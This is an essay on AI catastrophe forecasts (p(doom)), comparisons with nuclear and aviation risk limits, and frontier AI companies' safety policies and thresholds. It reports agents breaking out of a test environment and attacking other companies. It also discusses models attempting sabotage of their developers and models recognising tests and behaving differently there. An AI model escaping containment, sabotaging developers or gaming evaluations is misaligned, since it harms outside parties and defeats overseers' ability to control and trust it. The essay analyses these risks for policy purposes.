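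A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. This works because an asteroid strike is a purely physical event. The danger from AI also depends on what engineers invent and what governments do, and there is no accepted theory of either.

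That leaves the forecaster's own judgment. People sometimes trust a forecaster who can't explain her reasoning, because she has often been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a good record can't justify trust in this case.

Two hypothetical forecasters, F and G, each predict many events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Both know these probabilities. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that she never goes below 1%, so she gives 1% even to an event with a one in a million chance, overstating it 10,000-fold. A common way to score forecasters is to average the logarithms of the probabilities they gave to what actually happened.

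F and G give different forecasts for only one event in 100, and those forecasts differ only slightly. If G's minimum is ε (here 0.01), the expected gap between their average scores is roughly ε². Luck makes the average of N scores vary by about √(0.1/N), so detecting F's advantage takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million. With another common method, the Brier score, which squares the errors, it takes on the order of 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

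These totals are so large partly because Narayanan and Kapoor compare overall scores on two different sets of events. Someone who suspected G of exaggerating could look only at the events she gave a 1% chance. If she were right, about 20 out of 2,000 would happen. In the thought experiment, their true chances average 0.5%, so only about ten would. A result that low would come up only about 1% of the time if G's forecasts were accurate. So a few thousand forecasts of rare events can be enough to catch a forecaster who overstates small risks.

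But those events would be things like floods, coups and bank failures. Even a perfect record of forecasting them would be little evidence that the same person can forecast the effects of superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore depends more on the lack of similar past cases than on the hundred million forecasts.

They also give reasons to think the estimates are too high:

- People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues reinforce that belief.
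- Among people who work on AI safety, a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause.
- The forecasting community overlaps heavily with effective altruism, so forecasters may be more worried about AI than most people.
- Under the logarithmic score, someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens can never recover, while exaggerating a small risk costs very little. An unsure forecaster therefore does better to report a number near the top of her range.

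Selection probably explains some of the high numbers but not all, since the AI Impacts respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same 5% median as everyone else. Gary Marcus accepts that the insiders are sincere, but sees little reason to think they know much about the world beyond their technical specialism (Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*). Whether a hostile AI could kill everyone depends on war, disease and politics as well as computer science, and Marcus says he has never seen one of the pessimists work carefully through the part outside computer science.

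People who accept the numbers can interpret them very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would call someone an optimist only if that person's p(doom) were about a thousand times lower.

### "Not even wrong"

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts p(doom) with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish death records in 1662 to estimate that about 36 in 100 children died before the age of six. Anyone could repeat his sums, and the next year's records could prove him wrong. But no outcome would refute a 30% estimate of doom, because it allows for both everyone dying and all going well.

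The essay also draws on the philosopher Alan Hájek, who argued that a personal probability doesn't avoid the need for a reference class. Before judging how likely AI is to cause extinction, a person has to decide what kind of event that would be, such as a new technology going wrong, the loss of a species, or the arrival of a new form of intelligence. Each description suggests a different number, and no rule determines which is right.

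Some p(doom) estimates are much easier to test than others, so the claim that nothing could count against one goes a little too far. Suppose one person gives a 95% chance of extinction within ten years and another gives 10%. Humanity's survival over those ten years would be 18 times as likely on the second view (90% against 5%), so it would be strong evidence against the first. Hubinger's estimate is much harder to test. It implies a chance of just under 90% that humanity reaches 2036 safely, while someone who thinks the risk is zero would put that chance at 100%, so survival would only slightly favour the zero-risk view.

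Cosmos Institute would prefer researchers to make narrower claims that can be proved wrong, for example that a certain kind of training makes a model deceptive. It points out that governments fund preparations for pandemics without an agreed probability of the next one. Governments can pay for several approaches at once, start with cheap measures that are easy to reverse, and decide in advance which observed harms would lead them to do more.

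Some of the most pessimistic people also dislike the percentages. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, objects that routinely asking people for off-the-cuff numbers makes those numbers seem more important than they are (*Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*).

### Belief and plausibility

Readers can't tell from a single percentage whether a person has good evidence that a risk is 25% or almost no evidence at all. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes using evidence theory, a branch of mathematics, to separate the two cases. He works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University.

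If you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, how likely is a star on the next roll?

- At least one of the six sides has a star, so the evidence directly supports a figure of 1/6. Lohn calls this the *belief*.
- Up to four sides could have stars, since only two are known to be blank. The *plausibility* of a star is therefore 4/6.
- One of the three sides you have seen has a star, so your best guess at the *probability* might be 1/3.

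Lohn suggests asking experts to divide 100% among the evidence for a catastrophe, the evidence against it, and what they don't know. Belief is the percentage assigned to the evidence for, and plausibility is whatever remains after subtracting the evidence against. The gap between the two measures ignorance, and it closes when nothing is left unknown. To get a probability, he divides the evidence for by the sum of the evidence for and against.

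| | Evidence for (belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50% | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| An expert who thinks she knows nearly everything relevant | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| An expert who thinks she knows almost nothing | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 25% |

Both experts would answer "25%" if a journalist asked for their p(doom), but one means that she has weighed the evidence and it mostly points to safety, while the other means that she can rule out almost nothing. Hinton sounded much more like the second when he told CBS that the chance is somewhere between 1% and 99%.

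The method has its own problems. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, combining the two answers gives a belief of 32%, because each expert adds some evidence for catastrophe and neither has any against it. If they represent evidence against catastrophe, the combined belief is only 3% or 4%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses. Lohn concedes that the rules can give paradoxical results, and that belief and plausibility are, like probability, "attempts to quantify the unknowable". He advises officials to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

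### Why people use the numbers anyway

Forecasters who defend personal probabilities point out that everyone already makes claims about the future, usually in vaguer terms. Researchers asked 23 NATO officers what probabilities they attached to phrases such as "probable" and "highly unlikely", and their answers varied widely. Narayanan and Kapoor also use such a phrase when they write that restricting AI development is "likely to increase" the risk of extinction, which leaves open how likely the increase is and how large it would be.

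Numbers also make it easier to catch contradictions that a phrase like "very unlikely" would hide. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million. She also sees a 1% chance that AI will help hackers shut down the US power grid, and says such an attack would raise her estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. But 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, ten times her original figure, so at least one of her numbers has to change.

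Forecasts can also show how opinion responds to events. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the combined estimate that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021 and 45% in late January 2022. It reached 70% on 11 February, while some commentators were still writing that there would be no invasion, and Russian troops crossed the border 13 days later. This example supports the use of forecasting, but forecasters had many earlier invasions to learn from and the question was answered within months, neither of which is true of AI extinction.

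Governments can sometimes use a very imprecise probability. For example, a programme of safety tests might cost £1 billion and cut the chance of extinction by a thousandth of its current value. If preventing one death is worth £2 million, preventing eight billion is worth £16 quadrillion, and the tests are worth funding if the chance of extinction is above about one in 16,000. The superforecasters' 0.38% and Hubinger's 10% are both far above that, so a minister could approve the tests without deciding who is right.

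The same calculation gets much less helpful as the measures become more expensive. Whether to halt AI development for a decade depends heavily on whether the risk is 0.38% or 10%, and on how much a halt would reduce it, which p(doom) estimates don't include. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest for such decisions.

### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would still help if the risk turned out to be negligible. One reader of their essay asked whether, given the uncertainty, those policies should also help if the risk turned out to be high. If nobody can show that the risk is 10%, nobody can show that it is one in a million either.

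Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof is on people who want to restrict others' freedom, and that these people must justify their numbers. In their essay they therefore examine reasons why forecasts may be too high and set aside reasons why they may be too low. A free society treats most activities this way, which is why nobody has to prove that a novel is harmless before publishing it.

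Nuclear law requires a company to show that its reactor is safe enough to run, and a regulator would reject an application that said nobody knows the risk. By that standard, the lack of a proper risk assessment for AI is the developers' failure, and they can't use it as a defence. Much of the argument about p(doom) is about whether building advanced AI is more like running a reactor or more like publishing a novel, which requires no proof of safety.

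One worry is that this duty has no limit, because anyone can imagine a disaster and a company can't disprove them all. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, faced this problem before they switched on the Large Hadron Collider in 2008. Some people feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Five physicists wrote a safety report that didn't depend on anyone's estimate of the odds. They pointed out that cosmic rays have been causing collisions at least as energetic for billions of years, and that the Earth and the stars have survived. Answering this far-fetched fear took CERN very little effort, and other physicists could check the reasoning.

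AI developers have no such natural experiment, so the same demand would burden them much more. Before making it, a regulator could ask for a mechanism and for evidence that some of its steps can happen. Narayanan and Kapoor's aliens fail that test, while AI passes part of it. Hinton notes that a few years ago people thought rogue AI agents that communicate with each other were science fiction, and OpenAI's agents have since broken out of a test environment and attacked other companies. There is much less evidence for the later steps, from a few escaped agents to the death of everyone.

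This evidence seems strong enough to require developers to show that they can contain the systems they are about to train, but not to require the maker of every chatbot to prove that it won't cause human extinction. The leading companies would also have difficulty arguing that the hazard is too speculative to assess, since Anthropic warned its own investors about "existential risks to humanity".

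A second worry is that the duty might amount to a permanent ban. If no method can show that the risk from superintelligence is below one in a million, a rule that requires showing this forbids building superintelligence, however large the benefits.

The history of nuclear power suggests a less drastic standard. Before 1975, US regulators licensed dozens of reactors based on pessimistic assumptions, without a calculated probability of a serious accident. So industrial regulators don't always require a probability, but they require a safety argument, which they examine and can reject.

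### Are the industrial figures measured?

The contrast between guesses about AI and measurements in other industries is also overstated. Nuclear engineers have good records of how often pumps fail, but no commercial reactor has had one of its largest cooling pipes break completely. In the 2000s, the NRC estimated the frequency of such breaks by asking a panel of 12 specialists for their estimates and combining them.

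In January 1979, the NRC announced that it no longer considered the 1975 Reactor Safety Study's estimate of total risk reliable. An outside review had found that the study greatly understated its uncertainty. Two months later, a stuck valve and confused operators led to the accident at Three Mile Island. The Reactor Safety Study had identified small leaks and human error as major dangers, so its analysis was useful even though its estimate of total risk was unreliable.

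Reactors have now run for long enough to compare the US benchmark for core damage, one in 10,000 a year, with experience. The world's power reactors have accumulated a little over 20,000 reactor-years. The number of accidents depends on what one counts:

| What one counts | Number | Rate per 10,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents: Three Mile Island (1979), Chernobyl (1986), Fukushima (2011) | 3 | 1.5 |
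| Damaged cores, since Fukushima had three | 5 | 2.5 |
| Damaged cores, including smaller fuel melts at Fermi 1 in the United States (1966) and Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980) | 8 | 4 |
| Expected number if every reactor were exactly at the US benchmark | 2 | 1 |

Core damage frequency applies to each reactor, so the natural number to compare with the benchmark is five damaged cores, which is 2.5 times the two expected. But one tsunami damaged all three cores at Fukushima, so statistically they count as one accident. If reactors had accidents independently at exactly the benchmark rate, the chance of three or more in 20,000 reactor-years would be about 32%. The record therefore fits a risk of around one in 10,000 per reactor-year, but not one in 100,000, which would make the chance of three or more accidents only about 0.1%.

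The benchmark is American, and Chernobyl was a Soviet design that the NRC would never have licensed. The United States has had one serious core accident in about 5,000 reactor-years, which is too few to prove much either way. Experience helps even less with the newest designs. If 400 reactors each had a core damage frequency of one in a million a year, the first accident would take 2,500 years on average.

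### Downer on one in a billion

The aviation limit is harder still to verify. John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, argues in *Rational Accidents* (2024) that no test could show that a system fails less than once in a billion flight hours. To be 95% confident, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without a failure, which would take 1,000 aircraft flying day and night more than 340 years.

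The Boeing 787 shows how little even a long service record can prove. By the spring of 2025, the fleet had flown about 30 million hours in nearly 14 years without a fatal crash. That record could show with 95% confidence only that the rate of fatal crashes was below about one in 10 million hours. The limit for a single catastrophic failure condition is 100 times lower. In June 2025 an Air India 787 crashed at Ahmedabad, killing 241 of the 242 people aboard.

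Manufacturers therefore have to calculate what they can't test, and the calculation is only as reliable as its assumptions. Downer's best-known example is an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 that lost a large part of its roof in flight in 1988, killing a flight attendant. Engineers had expected any crack in the fuselage to stop at the edge of a small section and let the air out safely, but many tiny cracks joined up. Downer argues that experts can follow good practice and still be wrong about how a machine behaves, and that no calculation includes the mistakes they don't know they are making.

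Yet airliners are extremely safe. IATA counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024. That is roughly one per 12 million flight hours, compared with about one per million when regulators set their limit. The following year was worse, and the Air India crash accounted for more than half of that year's deaths on board.

Downer attributes this safety mainly to experience. New airliners closely resemble old ones, thousands of them fly every day, and investigators study each crash until they understand it. The record of earlier models is therefore good evidence about the next one. There are far fewer reactors, their designs vary more, and investigators have had only a handful of serious accidents to learn from, so he thinks official assurances about reactors deserve much less trust.

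If Downer is right, an AI company couldn't make its systems as safe as airliners just by copying the airliner calculation. It would also need long experience with systems that change slowly, but AI developers release new models every few months.

The industrial figures also rest partly on judgment, but experience limits how wrong they can be. Three core accidents in 20,000 reactor-years rule out average risks of both one in 1,000 and one in 100,000 per reactor-year. AI has no comparable record to rule out Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99% or LeCun's of near zero.

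### What remains of the comparison

If Hinton's 10% mainly expresses ignorance, it makes little sense to divide it by a reactor limit and conclude that AI is 100 or 10,000 times too dangerous, because the ratio wouldn't be meaningful. But one can still compare what each industry can show about the risk of disaster. In Lohn's terms, a reactor company has to reduce the plausibility of a disaster to a very low level before it may start. An AI developer who says "10%, but that's a guess" is admitting that he can't do this.

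The percentage can also be read as a report of what Hubinger believes. It is then fairly solid evidence about his state of mind, but weaker evidence about AI. The charge of recklessness in the Russian roulette argument depends only on his state of mind. The Space Shuttle is a reason to listen to the people who work on a machine, but NASA's engineers could draw on a long record of rocket flights, while Hubinger has no record of superintelligent systems.

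A government might reasonably discount his estimate for guesswork and selection effects. Dividing the 10% by 100 would leave a 0.1% chance of extinction over the decade, or about one in 10,000 a year. Britain's nuclear inspectors begin to call the risk to a member of the public unacceptable at that level.

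## What risk limits AI companies set for themselves

Amodei has not said what level of catastrophic risk would lead Anthropic to stop building AI. The company's safety policy gives no figure, and neither did OpenAI's April 2025 framework or Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework. All three companies rely mainly on *capability thresholds*, levels of AI ability at which they promise extra safeguards. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" without safeguards. But Koessler and colleagues note that the agreement let companies define the thresholds by what a model can do instead of by how much risk it creates.

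### Risk limits, capability thresholds and marginal risk

A risk limit for AI might cap the yearly chance that terrorists start a pandemic with an AI model's help at one in 10,000. A capability threshold might be the point at which a model can replace a world-class virologist. A marginal-risk test might let each new model add at most 0.02 percentage points to the risk from models already on sale.

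Suppose models already on sale bring the chance of such a pandemic to 1% a year. A company builds a slightly better model that would add 0.01 percentage points. The model can't quite replace the virologist, so it stays below the capability threshold, and it also passes the marginal-risk test. The company can truthfully report both results, but the total risk would be 1.01% a year, about 100 times the risk limit.

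The total risk can also grow with each release. If five companies each release four models like this every year, the total reaches 2% after five years. All 100 releases pass the marginal-risk test, because each company's baseline includes every earlier model.

A fixed baseline would show how much AI models have increased what a team can do. Anthropic suggests one in its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, which compares what a team could do using the new model with what it could do using, for example, nothing newer than the best models of 2023.

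Marginal risk, the risk a model adds, is still worth knowing, because withholding a model that adds none doesn't make anyone safer. The NRC also has a marginal test, under which it may accept a change that raises a plant's core damage frequency by up to one in 100,000 a year, but normally only if the plant's total frequency stays below the NRC's benchmark. The AI companies have marginal tests but no limit on total risk.

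### What Anthropic promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has thresholds for four kinds of AI system:

- those that significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons;
- those that can replace the scarce experts needed to invent new ones;
- those with enough access and independence to commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely;
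- those that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, especially in AI.

Anthropic's policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, for example that users will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. The aim is to keep catastrophic risks "reliably low". The policy doesn't define any of these phrases as a probability. If "significantly more likely" meant at least twice as likely, a rise from one in a million to two in a million would count, but a rise from 10% to 15% would not.

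The threshold for automated research is more precise. A company's models would reach it if they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. They would also reach it if AI had probably doubled the speed of progress and seemed likely to increase it further. Anthropic gives the example of a field that normally makes a ninefold gain in a year. At double the speed, it would make two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain. But this threshold measures how fast AI is improving and doesn't show how likely a disaster is.

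On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done, according to the filing quoted in Zinner (2026), *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Five days earlier METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR thought Anthropic's mid-July models might already have crossed the threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. The risk can therefore be low even after a model crosses a capability threshold, and the pandemic example shows that it can be high before then.

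### How low is "low"?

Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months. In its policy's change log, it promised that these reports would "quantify risk", but the headline ratings are in words rather than numbers. In August 2026 the company raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)).

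The argument behind that rating also relies on verbal probabilities. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. The company thinks that if they did, catastrophic harm would be "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

If Anthropic's "very unlikely" means 2% and its "somewhat likely" means 60%, leaving 40%, the chance of a catastrophe by this route could be as high as 0.02 × 0.4, or one in 125. If "very unlikely" instead means one in 10,000, the chance is at most one in 25,000. Anthropic's wording fits both results, and the level that Britain's nuclear inspectors call unacceptable, one in 10,000 a year, lies between them.

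Outside reviewers have questioned Anthropic's risk ratings. In February 2026 the company rated the risk from automated research "very low". METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported this rating, since its case rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complains that Anthropic concedes versions of his objections in several places in its August report without changing its conclusions. He also finds it odd that cyberattacks aren't among the main dangers the company assesses there.

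Anthropic's chief executive and its "responsible scaling officer" decide whether the assessment is good enough. The company must get an outside review if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers can publish their disagreement but can't stop a release, whereas nuclear and aviation regulators can refuse to let a plant or aircraft operate.

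### The promise to pause

Anthropic used to make a much stronger promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". This was a kind of risk limit, but Anthropic never put a number on "acceptable".

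Anthropic dropped the promise when it completely rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. According to Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In the policy itself, Anthropic explains the change as a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

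The company now separates the measures it will take regardless of its competitors from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It has therefore given a written reason for accepting more risk than it would if it had no competitors.

If the industry's total risk is high, Anthropic may still go ahead on the grounds that its own systems add relatively little to "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". It must then explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to promote regulation. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board must approve the report, and so must its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who appoint some of the directors. Anthropic also promises to admit when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they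 add little to the total.

These conditions make it harder for companies to use marginal risk as an excuse. But they depend heavily on the word "unavoidably". If five companies each regard the risk from the other four as unavoidable, all five can pass the test and no one is responsible for the total risk.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. If it has a clear lead in building a model past the automated-research threshold, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can already make that argument, Anthropic will match their safeguards before continuing. Neither promise covers a close race in which some competitors are careless, which is the situation the company says it fears.

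In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the filters that detect misuse, and is moving more than 100 people from capabilities work to safety and security. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the six-week delay in training its next model, which Amodei said he would extend if needed. Anthropic has not named a level of risk at which it would resume, so outsiders won't be able to tell whether it resumes because the danger has fallen or because its rivals are catching up.

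### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the "High" capability threshold if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and the "Critical" threshold if it could open up entirely new ones. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a High model, and must also have them during the development of a Critical one. The framework gives a number of deaths but not an acceptable frequency, and an F-N curve requires both.

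The framework also lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another company releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to say so publicly, to check that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to remain more protective than the other company. These conditions are tighter than Anthropic's, at least on paper, but OpenAI would judge for itself what counts as a meaningful increase.

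In June 2026, OpenAI argued that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules and that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). If so, governments should also decide how much risk is acceptable.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Under its September 2025 framework, when a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, which an internal committee judges before the model is released. Google said the aim was to reduce risks to manageable levels, but did not say how large a manageable risk is. It also treats some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little good if only one company adopted them.

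### The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies using evidence collected up to 3 June. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. No company got above a C− in the existential safety category, and most got a D or lower.

The Index found that company safety frameworks "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds". It advised Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk, and gave OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta similar advice. It also found that all four had weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally if they approached a dangerous limit.

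The institute campaigns on AI risk, and a seven-person panel chose the grades. One member was Russell, who wants companies to prove that the yearly risk of losing control is below one in 100 million. A different panel might well have graded existential safety less harshly. But anyone can read the companies' frameworks and confirm that the numbers are missing.

Russell overstated the evidence when he commented on the results that companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Anthropic's policy lets it proceed when the industry's total risk is high, but that isn't a plan to release a system it knows to be unsafe.

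A company can also publish numbers that do little to limit the risk of catastrophe. In August 2025 Musk's xAI said it would release a model only if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions, on subjects such as biological weapons, and lied less than half the time on a test of honesty. These limits are easy to check, but they apply to test scores, and nobody knows what chance of catastrophe a passing score corresponds to. The Index gave xAI an F and noted that the company had no procedure linking breaches of its thresholds to deployment decisions.

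### Using risk limits to set capability thresholds

In 2024 Koessler and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed a way to base capability thresholds on risk limits. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable. It would then identify how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and work out which abilities would push the risk over the limit and which safeguards would bring it back down. Day to day, the company would mostly rely on the resulting capability thresholds.

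Suppose the limit is a one in 10,000 yearly chance that a model helps someone start a pandemic, and that ten groups try each year. A model then reaches the capability threshold when it gives each group a one in 100,000 chance of success, because 10 × 1/100,000 is 1/10,000. If a new model would raise each group's chance to one in 1,000, the company needs safeguards that stop 99 of every 100 attempts. Critics can challenge the number of groups or the strength of the safeguards, which they can't do if the company only calls the risk "low".

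Setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company that has built an expensive model to decide that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues write that risk limits help companies spend safety money consistently across dangers and make them more likely to act on their risk estimates. A limit also doesn't commit a company to a particular safeguard that may soon be out of date.

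Their main argument against risk limits is that AI risk is extremely hard to estimate. In the pandemic example, if 100 groups try instead of ten, the threshold is ten times too lenient. AI is also a general-purpose technology with good and harmful uses, so it can cause harm in far more ways than a nuclear reactor can.

Strict limits can also tempt companies to produce low estimates. NASA's managers put the risk of losing a Shuttle far lower than their engineers did, and an AI company that could release a model only if its estimated risk was below a limit would have an obvious reason to produce an estimate that low.

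Another objection is that setting a limit requires difficult value judgments, such as how much harm the benefits of AI can justify. Capability thresholds require such judgments too. A company that allows a model to help amateurs a little with biology has accepted some risk of an attack, even if it hasn't calculated how much.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk limits inform decisions but not settle them alone until risk estimates become more reliable. They think regulators should eventually set the limits because they have the most legitimacy to do so. This is a reasonable compromise, but their example of a risk limit caps only how much a model may increase the chance of a damaging cyberattack. Without a limit on total risk as well, the risk could still rise gradually with each release.

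### The EU code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has more detailed requirements on acceptable risk than the Seoul agreement. The European Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it.

Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must define measurable "systemic risk tiers" for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must base the tiers on what a model can do, and may add estimates of risk. At least one tier for each danger must be one the model hasn't yet reached. For other major risks, a company may use different criteria if tiers wouldn't be suitable.

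The company must then explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for uncertainty and may continue developing or selling the model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

The code sets no acceptable probability of catastrophe, and a company can comply without estimating one. Each company chooses its own criteria and must justify them to the Commission's AI Office. This resembles a British safety case, except that British inspectors can also compare the safety case with published figures for the risk of death.

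### Attempts to calculate AI risk

A numerical limit is useful only if someone can produce an estimate to compare with it. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) tried to adapt the methods used for reactors and spacecraft. Their assessors systematically search a model's abilities, knowledge and access to the outside world for possible hazards. They trace how each hazard could lead to harm, and work backwards from harms to possible causes. They estimate how likely and how severe each outcome is, usually as a range, and record their evidence and assumptions. A software tool combines the results into a report card.

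Critics can see which step of an AI assessment they disagree with, as they can with a reactor assessment. But AI assessors have no equivalent of a generator's maintenance records to show how often a model tries to sabotage its developers.

Testing can supply only part of that record. If a model completes 10,000 test tasks without attempting sabotage, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a company that gives the model a million tasks a day would see about 300 attempts a day. This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in real use as in tests. Anthropic's August risk report notes as limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger. Evidence about one model may therefore reveal little about the next.

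*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet and colleagues, December 2025) compares risk management in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. All five fields combine probabilities with firm guarantees against the worst events, such as aviation's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. Touzet and colleagues want AI regulators to use both, with developers modelling the risks and regulators comparing the results with limits set in advance.

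AI developers can't yet guarantee that a model is safe, because its behaviour comes from training rather than part-by-part design. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for new kinds of AI whose safety developers could prove mathematically. This would solve the problem if it worked, but companies would have to replace the systems they are racing to improve.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* identifies gaps at an earlier stage. Most AI risk-management standards were written before general-purpose systems existed, for products with a limited purpose. Methods for predicting misuse are still immature, and most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their models. Any calculated total therefore leaves out the probability of scenarios that nobody has written down. The paper doesn't recommend a limit or a method for choosing one. It sorts the problems by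 whether researchers disagree about the science, AI companies' practices conflict with established risk management, or companies have failed to do what experts already agree on.

Cybersecurity is probably the easiest place to start. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Barrett and colleagues built nine step-by-step models of cyberattacks. They asked experts, and AI systems simulating experts, how an AI system with a given test score would change the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage they cause. The answers are still judgments, but some can be checked against records of real attacks. There are no such records for the danger that worries Hubinger, so an analyst modeling it would have to ask people like him for the missing numbers.
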